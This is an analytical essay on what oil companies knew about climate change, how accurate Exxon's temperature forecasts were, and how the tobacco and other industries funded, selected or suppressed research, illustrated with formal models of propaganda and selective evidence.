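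In his report, Lovelock told Shell that the world had warmed from 1850 to 1950, probably because of CO2, and that newer research showed it cooling, perhaps because sulphur pollution was blocking sunlight. Fossil fuels could cause either effect. The report therefore gave Shell good reason to think that its products could change the climate, but not to know whether they would warm or cool it. That uncertainty matters because survivors of a 2021 typhoon in the Philippines are suing Shell in London, partly on the ground that it has known since at least the mid-1960s that fossil fuels were the main cause of climate change.

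Shell treated Lovelock's work as confidential. Rothschild reprimanded him for discussing it with Shell staff outside his immediate circle, and in early 1967 forbade him to discuss it with "non Shell people". In his third report, that May, Lovelock described the possible consequences as "so unpleasant" that they justified more research.

The evidence from Shell is much clearer for the following two decades. DeSmog's *Lost Decade* draws on 201 documents compiled by the Dutch climate activist Vatan Hüzeir. They indicate that Shell supported greenhouse effect research from the mid-1970s. Common Dreams quotes a warning of "major climatic changes" from a 1975 study in which Shell was involved. From 1981, the company also commissioned its own reports on the subject.

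The most thorough of these is *The Greenhouse Effect* (Jacobs, Griffiths and colleagues, 1988), a confidential review that six Shell employees completed in 1986 for the company's environmental committee. They warned that by the time warming became detectable, it might be too late to reverse. According to Scientific American's *Shell Grappled with Climate Change 20 Years Ago, Documents Show*, they also calculated that Shell's products accounted for 4 percent of the world's carbon emissions in 1984. But they thought the "main burden" of dealing with the problem lay with governments and consumers rather than the energy industry.

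In 1989 Shell's planners wrote two scenarios. In one, emissions peaked around 2000 and CO2 stayed within 400 ppm. In the other, emissions kept rising, bringing storms, droughts and a refugee crisis in which "civilization could prove a fragile thing". Planners write scenarios to explore what might happen, not necessarily what they expect, so Franta goes a little too far in describing this as a prediction that only an immediate move away from fossil fuels could prevent catastrophe. But Shell's planners clearly considered the second scenario plausible enough to show managers.

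Total's first known warning appeared in its company magazine in 1971, in an article by the geographer François Durand-Dastès. He forecast that CO2 would reach 400 ppm around 2010 and that the air might warm by 1 to 1.5°C. If polar ice melted, he wrote, "the catastrophic consequences are easy to imagine". Total printed about 6,000 copies for executives, employees and business partners, and anyone could read the magazine at the French National Library. The article is evidence that Total's management had access to the warning, but not that the company investigated or accepted it. Bonneuil and colleagues found no mention of climate change in either Total's or Elf's magazines from 1972 to 1988.

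The evidence of what executives knew is better for Elf, which Total absorbed in 1999. In early 1986 Tramier told the executive committee in his annual report that the build-up of greenhouse gases would "inevitably" change the environment. He wrote that all the models predicted warming, though its size remained uncertain. He added that people were already proposing to tax fossil fuels and that the industry would have to prepare to defend itself.

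### How accurate the forecasts were

Supran and colleagues compared Exxon's temperature forecasts with the temperatures later observed. They searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers from 1982 to 2014. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003 contained usable projections, 16 in total. Company scientists produced 12 of the 16 with models they built or ran themselves, usually with academic colleagues. The other four came from outside models, including one from the IPCC's 2001 report.

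The simplest test compares projected and observed warming per decade, from the year of each document up to 2019 or the end of the forecast. Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if statistical and model uncertainty could explain its difference from observed warming. The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, close to the average of 0.19 ± 0.03°C in 18 academic and government projections published between 1970 and 2007.

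A forecaster can pass this test through luck, for instance by expecting too little CO2 but overestimating how strongly the climate reacts to it. The second test therefore adjusts for the amount of CO2. It starts with forcing, the extra energy that CO2 traps, in watts per square metre:

Forcing = 5.35 × ln(new CO2 ÷ old CO2)

Doubling CO2 gives a forcing of about 3.7, so the warming that a model implies for each doubling is:

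Implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × temperature change ÷ forcing

Suppose a model assumes that CO2 rises from 340 to 410 ppm and predicts 0.7°C of warming. The forcing is about 1.0 watt per square metre, and the implied warming is 3.7 × 0.7 ÷ 1.0, or about 2.6°C per doubling. A second model that predicted the same 0.7°C but expected CO2 to reach only 380 ppm would do equally well on the first test. Its implied warming would be about 4.4°C per doubling, which would expose the mistake. (Supran and colleagues fitted a trend through all the years rather than using only the first and last, and for the real world they used estimates of forcing from all human causes.)

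The share of accurate projections depends on the test and on whether one counts every projection or groups those that appeared together as one dataset:

| Test | Each projection | Each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Warming over time | 10 of 16 (63%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Warming for a given forcing | 12 of 16 (75%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its errors with those of a forecast that temperatures would not change. A perfect projection scores 100 percent, one that does only as well as the no-change forecast scores zero, and a worse one scores below zero. If the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model predicts 0.15°C, its error is a quarter of the no-change forecast's error, so it scores 75 percent. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent on both tests. Those from the company's own models averaged 72 percent on the first test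 and 75 percent on the second. The three forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on the first test.

The earliest projection, which Black presented in 1977, greatly overestimated warming and scored below zero on both tests. Exxon's executives would have been more accurate if they had assumed no warming at all than if they had relied on this projection, though they would have been wrong about the direction of temperature change.

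These results are impressive, but the percentages are less precise than they look. Seven of the 16 projections came from a single model in 1985, so they are not independent successes. Five date from 1994 or later, after the IPCC's first report, so they are not evidence of early knowledge. Excluding them makes little difference, since the 11 earlier projections still average about 61 percent on the first test. A forecast of "no change" is also easy to beat in a warming world.

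The agreement between Exxon's scientists and independent scientists at the time is better evidence of what the company knew than the accuracy of its forecasts. Nobody at Exxon in 1982 could have known how well the company's forecast would match the next 37 years. Exxon's scientists also reported similar uncertainty, about ±21 percent compared with ±16 percent for independent scientists. Exxon's range of projected warming did not include zero, and Supran and colleagues found no document in which company scientists suggested that human-caused warming would not happen.

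Most of the people who uncovered this history have a stake in how others judge it. Harvard University and a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund paid for Supran and colleagues' study. Supran and Oreskes have both given expert input to climate lawsuits, and Oreskes has been a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that has filed complaints against ExxonMobil. Supran and colleagues state that the firm had no role in their study. The Center for Climate Integrity, which campaigns to hold oil companies accountable, helped fund *Early oil industry knowledge of CO2 and global warming* (Franta, 2018). These ties are a good reason to check the work. The forecasts are fairly easy to check because Supran and colleagues published their data and code. The historians' judgments about what executives understood are harder to check and call for more caution.

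### Whether any of it was secret

The companies can reply, with good evidence, that the science was public. Exxon's most accurate forecast, with a skill score of 99 percent, appeared in a 1985 US Department of Energy volume. Laurmann had argued in *Science* for an immediate move away from fossil fuels a year before he briefed the API's task force. According to *A History of Unsustainability*, a dissertation on the US government's response to climate science, rising CO2 had come up at a congressional hearing by the late 1950s. In 1979, a National Academy of Sciences panel under Jule Charney of MIT estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the world by about 3°C.

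On the main scientific points, the companies' private documents usually came after the public ones:

| Private document | Earlier public finding | Company behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelock's first report to Shell, 1966 | White House report, 1965 | 1 year |
| Stanford Research Institute report to the API, 1968 | White House report, 1965 | 3 years |
| Black's briefing at Exxon, 1977 | Computer model giving 2°C per doubling, 1967 | 10 years |
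| Exxon's primer, 1982 | Charney report, 1979 | 3 years |
| Shell's greenhouse study, 1986 | Charney report, 1979 | 7 years |

Exxon's numbers were also similar to those of scientists outside the company. Its 1982 forecast was that the world would be 1.3°C warmer at 600 ppm of CO2 than at 450 ppm, or about 3.1°C warmer per doubling. The claim that "Exxon knew" is therefore false if it means that Exxon knew before everyone else. Tobacco company insiders, by contrast, were many years ahead of the government in what they knew about nicotine.

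Shell makes the same argument in the typhoon case. It denies having had "unique knowledge". Changemakr Asia's *Philippines Typhoon Survivors Sue Shell in UK Over Climate Harm* reports that Shell points to *Climate of Concern*, a film it released in 1991. The film's narrator said that global warming was not yet certain but that many people thought waiting for final proof "would be irresponsible". The film makes it unlikely that Shell was trying to hide the problem.

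Supran and colleagues can accept nearly all of this, because they accuse ExxonMobil of contradicting its own science. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's statement *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran said that the company's "own data contradicted its public statements". One example is the gap between Exxon's papers and its advertisements. In another, from 2015, its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate effects of 600 ppm would differ from those of 450 ppm, because "the models simply are not that good". Tillerson may have been thinking of regional effects such as rainfall, which models predict less well than average temperature. But Exxon's own scientists had answered the question for global temperature in a 1982 forecast, and his listeners would not have guessed that. The accusation does not depend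 on whether that forecast was secret, and publishing similar results in journals makes the company's later statements harder to excuse.

The charge of contradiction does not apply to periods when companies kept quiet, as Total and Elf did in their magazines for most of the 1970s and 1980s. The typhoon survivors also accuse Shell of failing to disclose what it knew. Shell's defence against that accusation is much stronger, at least for the basic science. It is weaker for its staff's conclusions about the company itself, such as its 4 percent share of the world's carbon emissions, which investors and governments could not have read in the Charney report.

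## How companies paid for research that served them

Cigarette makers had their own scientists, but they also gave hundreds of millions of dollars to outside scientists, mostly for work that had little to do with cigarettes.

On 14 December 1953 the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to studies linking smoking with lung cancer. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* says the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton attended that meeting, while Trinity College's *Fake News* says it joined the next day. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) says John Hill, the firm's head, convinced the executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it.

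The companies then founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. They promised that a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity" would direct it and that researchers with no stake in the industry would advise it. Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

Sugar companies had already set up a similar research foundation in 1943. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. Many works, including *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (2026), treat tobacco as the model that other industries copied. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) argues instead that the sugar industry invented many of the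 methods. Hockett's move makes it likely that the tobacco industry borrowed from the sugar industry, but it doesn't show how much.

### Sound research on other subjects

In 1959 the committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors, but not smoking. The cigarette maker Liggett & Myers had complained in a 1958 document that the committee's advisers were supporting, "almost without exception", projects with no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 the industry's law firm, Covington & Burling, described most of the work as broad, basic research that was not designed to test the case against cigarettes.

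This was distraction research, meaning sound research that a company funds because it draws attention to causes or harms other than its product. For example, a geneticist may correctly find that lung cancer runs in certain families. Smoking could still cause most cases, since genes may affect which smokers fall ill, but a company's lawyer can offer the finding to a jury as another explanation for one smoker's cancer. Research on stress served the same purpose for heart disease. According to Galison and Proctor, the industry funded leading scholars of stress and of cholesterol.

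A study that found nothing useful could still help, because the companies could advertise how much they had spent and say that the answer remained unknown. Tobacco Tactics puts the spending that the industry disclosed at more than $300 million over about 40 years, while Proctor puts the total at $450 million. Critics were in an awkward position, since they seemed to be arguing against further research. (The next section explains how a selection of true findings can mislead even a careful reader.)

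The council's grants produced more than 7,000 papers, and by Proctor's count its grantees went on to win at least ten Nobel Prizes. He argues that the bias can't be seen in any single paper, only in the whole list of subjects. That is probably right, but it makes the charge harder to prove, because a cancer charity might also spend heavily on genetics and viruses. The insiders' complaints are better evidence than the list, because they show that people in the industry knew the research was avoiding the main question.

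### Projects the lawyers chose

The council's Scientific Advisory Board consisted of respected researchers, but they did not review everything the council funded. According to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, industry lawyers took direct responsibility for many funding decisions from 1966. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on the "special projects" these lawyers chose. That is only about 3 to 5 percent of the totals above, so the lawyers seem to have chosen a small part of the council's research, though it was the part most closely tied to litigation.

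In 1978 Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's chief lawyer, told his chairman that the council had begun as a public relations effort, but that special projects now sought scientists and doctors who "might serve as industry witnesses in lawsuits or in a legislative forum". *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of Brown & Williamson documents, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects. In the racketeering case, the US Department of Justice (2003) alleged that all the major cigarette makers had approved their lawyers' recommendations.

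Putting lawyers in charge also helped the companies claim that research reports were confidential legal advice. In 1986 another Brown & Williamson lawyer, J.K. Wells, advised that British American Tobacco "cease producing information" helpful to plaintiffs in Canada, Germany, Brazil and elsewhere.

Any defendant may hire expert witnesses, and it makes sense for lawyers to choose them. But the companies had told the public that independent scientists would guide the research. A reader who saw the council's name on a paper could easily have assumed that its scientific advisers had approved the project.

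### Reynolds, Seitz and the value of good science

R.J. Reynolds also ran a large medical research programme, usually put at $45 million. Its principal scientific adviser was Frederick Seitz, a former head of both Rockefeller University and the National Academy of Sciences, according to SourceWatch's *Frederick Seitz*. *Philosophers and Priests*, a set of notes to the book *The Parrot and the Igloo*, quotes a message in which the industry cited both positions to reassure the reader about a project Seitz was coordinating.

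The most famous beneficiary was Stanley Prusiner, who won the 1997 Nobel Prize for his work on prions, misfolded proteins that cause fatal brain diseases. The discovery was real and important, but Proctor says Reynolds funded almost all of the research, partly because it wanted to encourage explanations of disease that did not involve cigarettes.

This is the best defence of industry funding, and critics of the practice accept part of it. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* (2025) acknowledges that corporate money has helped many branches of science to advance. The grants generally didn't buy the scientists' opinions either, since the 1991 survey of council grantees found that the vast majority thought smoking deadly. But this defends the scientists much better than the companies, because Reynolds could pay for excellent work on prions and still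 use the funding to suggest that it was looking hard for the causes of disease.

Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* reports that 52 of the 95 American medical schools that answered a 1992 survey had received tobacco money, and that Rockefeller University received $7.2 million between 1975 and 1988. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) quotes a 1978 handbook that advised regulated companies to hire leading experts or give them grants. The handbook said this would at least make the experts less likely to testify for the other side.

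### Research on smoke that stayed unpublished

When companies studied their own product, they could engage in biased production by funding new studies and publishing only the ones with favourable results. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany in 1970. Its coordinator, the Swedish professor Ragnar Rylander, sent the results to executives in the United States, who decided what to release. According to Bero, the laboratory did not publish its evidence that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. It did publish a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea.

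*The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reports that after experiments on nicotine addiction in rats gave Philip Morris results it did not want, the company told the lead scientist to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish.

Companies could also shape a study while hiding their part in it. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama published an influential Japanese study that linked second-hand smoke with lung cancer. The industry reasonably objected that some of his "non-smokers" might really be smokers, which would make other people's smoke look more dangerous than it was. Tobacco companies paid for a new Japanese study to support this objection. The law firm Covington & Burling managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it, but the published paper named only one author, an industry consultant called Lee. The paper acknowledged tobacco funding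 but did not explain these roles.

E. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had kept the data and did not know that Lee had published. Yano later reported that Lee had left out data that did not support the industry's objection, and that the full data changed the conclusion.

### From the journal to the hearing room

Three cigarette makers founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Outside scientists reviewed some of its projects, and 70 percent of those concerned pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives approved the rest, almost two-thirds of which dealt with second-hand smoke, but most of these measured how much smoke people breathed rather than whether it made them ill. Low readings would have supported the industry's claim that non-smokers breathed too little smoke to suffer serious harm.

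Six of the center's researchers testified at government hearings, and every statement they submitted supported the industry's position. One study concluded that good ventilation could keep indoor air clean despite moderate smoking, and witnesses used it to argue against smoking restrictions. A congressional subcommittee later found altered and fabricated data in the study.

The tobacco industry also sponsored scientific meetings and cited papers from those meetings as if they had passed peer review. Bero and colleagues compared 297 papers from meetings on passive smoking with 100 journal articles on the subject. They found that 46 percent of the meeting papers agreed with the industry that tobacco was not harmful, compared with 20 percent of the journal articles. They also found that 22 percent of the meeting papers disclosed who had paid for the work, compared with 60 percent of the journal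 articles.

*British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes how J.J. Boddewyn, whose name appeared on reports about such bans, agreed to testify to New Zealand lawmakers for $10,000 plus travel expenses.

### How strongly funding predicted conclusions

The best-known measurement is a 1998 analysis by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published from 1980 to 1995. They found the reviews through two medical databases and a collection of papers from scientific meetings. They scored each review's quality and recorded its conclusion, topic and year, whether it had passed peer review, and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

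According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, 94 percent of the reviews by authors with industry ties found passive smoking harmless. The full counts work out as follows:

| Authors | Not harmful | Other conclusions | Share "not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Without industry ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

Odds are the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it does not. The odds were 29 ÷ 2, or 14.5, for authors with industry ties and 10 ÷ 65, or about 0.15, for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 94. After Barnes and Bero adjusted for the other factors, the ratio was 88.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5. The interval is wide because only two reviews by authors with industry ties reached any other conclusion.

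The BMJ report misread the odds ratio when it said that authors with tobacco industry ties were "88 times more likely" to find passive smoking harmless. They were about seven times more likely (94 percent compared with 13 percent).

Industry ties were the only factor that clearly predicted a review's conclusion. Bero takes this to mean that sponsorship influenced conclusions independently of quality, but the data are too limited to show that. The odds ratio for quality was 1.5, with an interval from below 0.1 to 67.5, so quality might have mattered a great deal or not at all.

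The study also cannot show that money changed anyone's mind. The companies may have paid authors to alter their views, or they may have looked for authors who already doubted the danger. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* provides some evidence of influence, since it concerns a tobacco-funded review whose conclusions changed. Defenders of such funding reply that academic authors keep final approval of what they publish. Whether the companies changed authors' views or chose authors who already held them matters a lot to anyone accusing a particular scientist of selling a conclusion. It hardly matters to a judge or legislator, because in either case the industry's reviews were predictable and gave very little information about smoke.

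The industry countered that passive smoking looks worse than it is because journals prefer to publish positive findings. Bero calls this argument invalid because about 20 percent of the published peer-reviewed articles had no statistically significant result. Her conclusion is too strong, since that figure doesn't show how many such studies were never published, and her own interviews with researchers found that studies without significant results took about two years longer to publish.

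### People and institutes that moved to climate

In 1984 Seitz founded the George C. Marshall Institute with two other scientists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg. A year earlier Nierenberg had written the summary of a National Academy of Sciences report, advising that it was "probably wiser not to act aggressively" on carbon dioxide. The institute later blamed the sun for global warming in a report that the White House received warmly. Goldberg and Vandenberg say its private funding often came through fossil fuel shell companies or think tanks. In 1992 William O'Keefe of the API cited the institute's work to argue against climate policy, and he later became the institute's chief executive.

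These connections show that the same people and arguments moved between the two debates, but they don't show that oil money made Seitz a sceptic. Goldberg and Vandenberg describe the institute's members as Cold War physicists eager to stay close to government, a motive that doesn't depend on oil money.

The two industries also cooperated directly. *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained* reports that tobacco companies worked with the American Petroleum Institute and other business groups on laws about which research could support a policy. Philip Morris wanted European officials to disregard any study that found a hazard less than doubled the risk of disease. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by roughly 20 percent, so the rule would have excluded studies showing this, no matter how many agreed.

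### Counting only the costs

In 1991 the API also paid the consulting firm Charles River Associates for an economic study. The study's author, David Montgomery, concluded that a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions would require a tax of $200 per ton and shrink the US economy by 1.7 percent by 2020. He claimed, on what Franta calls scant evidence, that preventing warming would bring no economic benefit before 2100. The firm's later models assigned no value to the benefits. If a policy costs $100 billion and prevents $150 billion of damage, a study that counts only costs will show a $100 billion loss, even if its arithmetic is correct.

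The models' assumptions also raised the estimated cost of limiting emissions. The models assumed that the existing economy was already optimal, so any limit on emissions had to hurt it. They also assumed that countries would cut emissions mainly by using less energy rather than by switching to cleaner sources. When the models included clean energy, they assumed it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in the optimistic case.

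Paul Bernstein, one of the economists, told Franta that he thought the API knew the models would produce the answer it wanted. He still considers the analyses sound estimates of cost, but regrets that he could not tell "the whole story". He thinks people should have used the models to compare ways of reaching the same climate goal, not to decide whether to act.

Politicians used these studies to argue against climate policy. In 1997 Senator Chuck Hagel cited Charles River Associates in support of a resolution against the Kyoto climate treaty, without mentioning that the oil industry had paid for the study. In 2009 a member of the House called the firm "independent". When President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement, he cited a report by Montgomery, Bernstein and others, who had by then left Charles River Associates for another firm.

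Franta, who has been a consulting expert in climate lawsuits, calls the studies biased. They certainly left out the benefits of cutting emissions, but it is less clear that oil money raised their cost estimates. The US Department of Energy said in 1991 that the same 20 percent cut would need a tax of $500 per ton, more than twice Montgomery's figure. But the Clinton administration's later estimates were far below those of Charles River Associates. Bernstein notes that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced similar work, though that group also had fossil fuel funding.

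A company that pays for a cost estimate and says so is lobbying, not manufacturing doubt. The reports appear to have disclosed their funding, since Franta notes that the 1991 study named its sponsor, but the API's publicity often omitted it. In a 1992 letter to *The New York Times*, O'Keefe called Charles River Associates "an economics research organization" without mentioning that his association had paid it.

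### Lists of tactics

The 1998 settlements closed the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. Two years later, Philip Morris started a research programme with a similar structure, and three of its six advisers had worked with the Center for Indoor Air Research. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (2023) describes the same pattern in a foundation that Philip Morris International backed in 2017.

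Researchers have tried to classify such tactics so that people can recognise them in other industries. Legg and colleagues reviewed 68 publications and sorted what they found into 19 strategies:

| Industry | Strategies found, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 19 |
| Chemicals and manufacturing | 18 |
| Fossil fuels | 17 |
| Drugs and medical technology | 16 |
| Food and drink | 15 |
| Alcohol | 12 |
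| Mining and other extraction | 12 |
| Gambling | 10 |

Companies in all eight industries used the same seven strategies. They funded "safe" research, suppressed unfavourable results, attacked or misrepresented other people's science, recruited outsiders to repeat their message, produced their own summaries of the evidence, promoted their views at meetings, and sought press coverage.

The ranking partly reflects how many internal documents researchers have from each industry, and Legg and colleagues warn that a gap in their table is not evidence of good behaviour. It also depends on how researchers label the tactics. In Goldberg and Vandenberg's list of 28 tactics, only the tobacco industry is listed as improperly questioning whether a correlation showed causation, yet the Marshall Institute arguably did the same when it attributed global warming to the sun.

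The list by Legg and colleagues also has no honest companies for comparison, so most of the seven shared strategies, such as holding meetings and talking to journalists, are weak evidence of deception. Suppressing unfavourable results and misrepresenting other people's findings are much harder to explain innocently.

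## How true but selected evidence misleads people

Many of the studies that cigarette makers funded or publicised were sound. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) found, using a mathematical model, that sound studies can still mislead a policymaker who reasons carefully if somebody else chooses which studies the policymaker sees.

### The model

People in the model choose between two actions, A and B. Everyone knows that A succeeds half the time, but they don't know whether B's success rate is somewhat above half or the same distance below it. B is in fact the better choice. In the tobacco case, A might stand for continuing to smoke and B for quitting, with success meaning that the person stays healthy.

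Scientists start with random beliefs about whether B is better than A. In each round, those who favour B run a study, which consists of trying B a set number of times, and share the result with the colleagues they are in touch with. Those who favour A learn about B only from others. All of them then revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much evidence should change a belief.

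Policymakers do no research. They start out doubting B, hear from some or all of the scientists, and revise their beliefs by the same rule. The propagandist sees every study but shows policymakers only those in which B succeeded less than half the time. This is selective sharing, or publicising only the genuine, independent studies that happen to favour the company. The propagandist doesn't change any result or influence any scientist.

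Weatherall and colleagues ran each version of the model 1,000 times, with between 4 and 50 scientists, and recorded what policymakers believed once every scientist was more than 99 percent sure of the truth. Policymakers were only slightly less sure of the truth than the scientists when there was no propagandist, but with one they often ended up nearly certain that A was better.

### A worked example

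Suppose B really succeeds 60 percent of the time, the only other possibility anyone considers is 40 percent, and each study has 10 trials. About 17 percent of honest studies will find fewer than 5 successes by chance. If scientists publish 30 studies, about five will make B look worse than A.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

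New odds = old odds × (chance of the result if B's rate is 60% ÷ chance of the result if it is 40%)

Each success multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. A study with 4 successes and 6 failures therefore multiplies the odds by 1 ÷ 1.5², or 0.444.

A policymaker who starts out 50 percent confident in the truth has odds of 1. If the propagandist shows them five genuine studies with 4 successes each, and they do the arithmetic correctly, the odds fall to 0.444⁵, or about 0.017, which is a probability of 1.7 percent. Seeing all 30 studies, with about 180 successes and 120 failures, would have raised the odds to about 37 billion to one in favour of the truth.

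Hearing directly from scientists helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. An average study, with 6 successes, multiplies the odds by 2.25, which cancels one study with 4 successes. A policymaker who heard from both the propagandist and five scientists with average results would be back at 50 percent.

### When selective sharing works best

The propagandist depends on studies that come out wrong by chance, and small studies do so much more often. Here is what happens when scientists divide the same 300 trials in different ways, if B's true rate is 60 percent:

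| Trials per study | Number of studies | Chance that a study makes B look worse | Expected number of such studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 40% | 120 |
| 10 | 30 | 17% | 5 |
| 50 | 6 | 6% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 3 | 2% | 0.05 |

A large study that points the wrong way is more persuasive than a small one that does, but it is so rare that the propagandist usually has none to share. The exception is when B is barely better than A. Weatherall and colleagues found that if B's true rate is 50.1 percent, somewhat larger studies can point the wrong way more often than very small ones, partly because very small studies often end in a tie.

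Having more scientists study a question can make it easier to mislead a policymaker, who has time to listen to only a few of them, say five. If the number of scientists doubles from 30 to 60, the policymaker still hears from five, but the propagandist has about ten misleading studies to pass on instead of five.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that scientists often do better when they communicate less, because they are less likely to settle too soon on a wrong answer. But they also take longer to agree, which gives a propagandist more time to collect misleading studies. If those studies already outweigh what policymakers hear from scientists, a longer debate moves policymakers further from the truth.

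Selective sharing also misleads people much less when the true effect is large. If B succeeded 70 percent of the time, only about 5 percent of 10-trial studies would make it look worse than A. The model therefore does not fit the most famous tobacco case, lung cancer in smokers, very well, because a study of reasonable size would very rarely miss such a large difference in risk between heavy smokers and non-smokers. It fits second-hand smoke much better, because second-hand smoke raises the risk far less. Still, the industry did find studies it could use. According to Zócalo Public Square, dozens of sound studies have found no link between tobacco products and cancer, while hundreds have found one.

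### Running studies and hiding some of them

In a second version of the model, the propagandist uses biased production, as Philip Morris did at its German laboratory. The propagandist conducts its own studies as honestly as the scientists do, but publishes only those that make B look bad.

A bigger budget makes this more effective because it pays for more studies, and so for more unfavourable ones. How the propagandist divides the money also matters. Suppose there is enough for 1,000 trials and B's true success rate is 60 percent. One large study would almost certainly favour B, so it would be useless to the propagandist. A thousand one-trial studies would produce about 400 failures, and if the propagandist published only those, B would appear never to work. Nobody would take a one-trial study seriously, so the propagandist's best choice is the smallest study that a journal will print.

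When a company promotes its own studies instead of independent scientists' results, extra independent scientists help policymakers. This is one reason selectively sharing independent studies can be the better strategy for a company, especially in a large field that studies a small effect. Selective sharing also costs very little, and the studies come from scientists with no connection to the company. Fraud is riskier than either method and often less effective.

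Journalists can have a similar effect without intending to. Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a reporter who gives policymakers one study from each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than if the reporter had picked two studies at random. In the worked example, a balanced pair provides on average about a quarter as much evidence as a random pair.

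### Funding scientists who already agree

A company can also influence which studies exist without hiding any. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drug companies did this with medicines for irregular heartbeats. These come before most heart attacks, so some cardiologists reasoned that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown's more cautious group at Harvard tested whether patients on the drugs survived, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

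The companies funded the second group. Those researchers published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their method became the standard one. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands. The companies had not needed to corrupt Morganroth, who held the same views before he took industry money.

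Holman and Bruner model a process they call industrial selection. In their model, 20 scientists compare a harmful drug with no treatment, using different methods, some of which make the drug look better than it is. A company pays the scientists whose methods most favor the drug to run more trials. Those scientists' results then reach more colleagues, and they train more newcomers, who copy their methods. A scientist who goes from 75 trials per round to 175 becomes more than twice as likely to train the next newcomer. As funding rises, the community becomes less likely to reach the right answer, even though every scientist in it is honest.

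Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the company in this model knows in advance how each scientist's results will tend to come out, which no real company could. They built a version in which the company has to learn this by funding scientists and seeing what they find. They expected this to weaken the effect, but the company could still prevent agreement on the truth, and did so more easily when scientists' methods varied more. Their objection also matters less for the heart drugs, because the companies could learn from published papers which method a cardiologist used.

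Industrial selection may also settle part of a dispute about sugar. In the 1960s a sugar industry foundation paid Harvard researchers for a review that blamed heart disease on fat and played down the role of sugar. Critics called this a conspiracy. Two historians replied that the researchers already blamed fat, and that the leading critic of sugar had received money from the dairy and egg industries. This is a good defence of the researchers, but it doesn't clear the sugar industry, which could shift the balance of published work by paying people who already agreed with it.

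### Changing the subject

*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) uses a simple causal model to show how distraction research, such as the tobacco industry's work on genetics and stress, can change beliefs about a product it never mentions. In the paper's example, the model gives obesity two possible causes, sugary drinks and lack of exercise.

Suppose a person thinks it 60 percent likely that sugary drinks are driving up obesity and 40 percent likely that lack of exercise is. The chance of a rise in obesity is 10 percent if neither cause is at work, 80 percent if one is, and 90 percent if both are. When the person learns that obesity has in fact risen, their belief that drinks are responsible should go up from 60 to 77 percent. If they then learn for certain that lack of exercise is a cause, it should fall again:

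(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.63

The research on exercise has brought the person almost back to their original belief, though the research did not cover drinks. Statisticians call this "explaining away". A doctor reasons the same way when a positive flu test makes pneumonia a less likely cause of a patient's cough.

Someone who reasons correctly from accurate evidence will still end up with a distorted picture if they hear a great deal about other causes of a disease and little about the product. O'Connor and Freeborn argue that companies choose which causes to publicise, and tend to choose those the public has not yet thought about. Coca-Cola funded and promoted research on exercise, not on soda and diabetes. The tobacco research committee publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who had convincingly shown that asbestos causes lung cancer.

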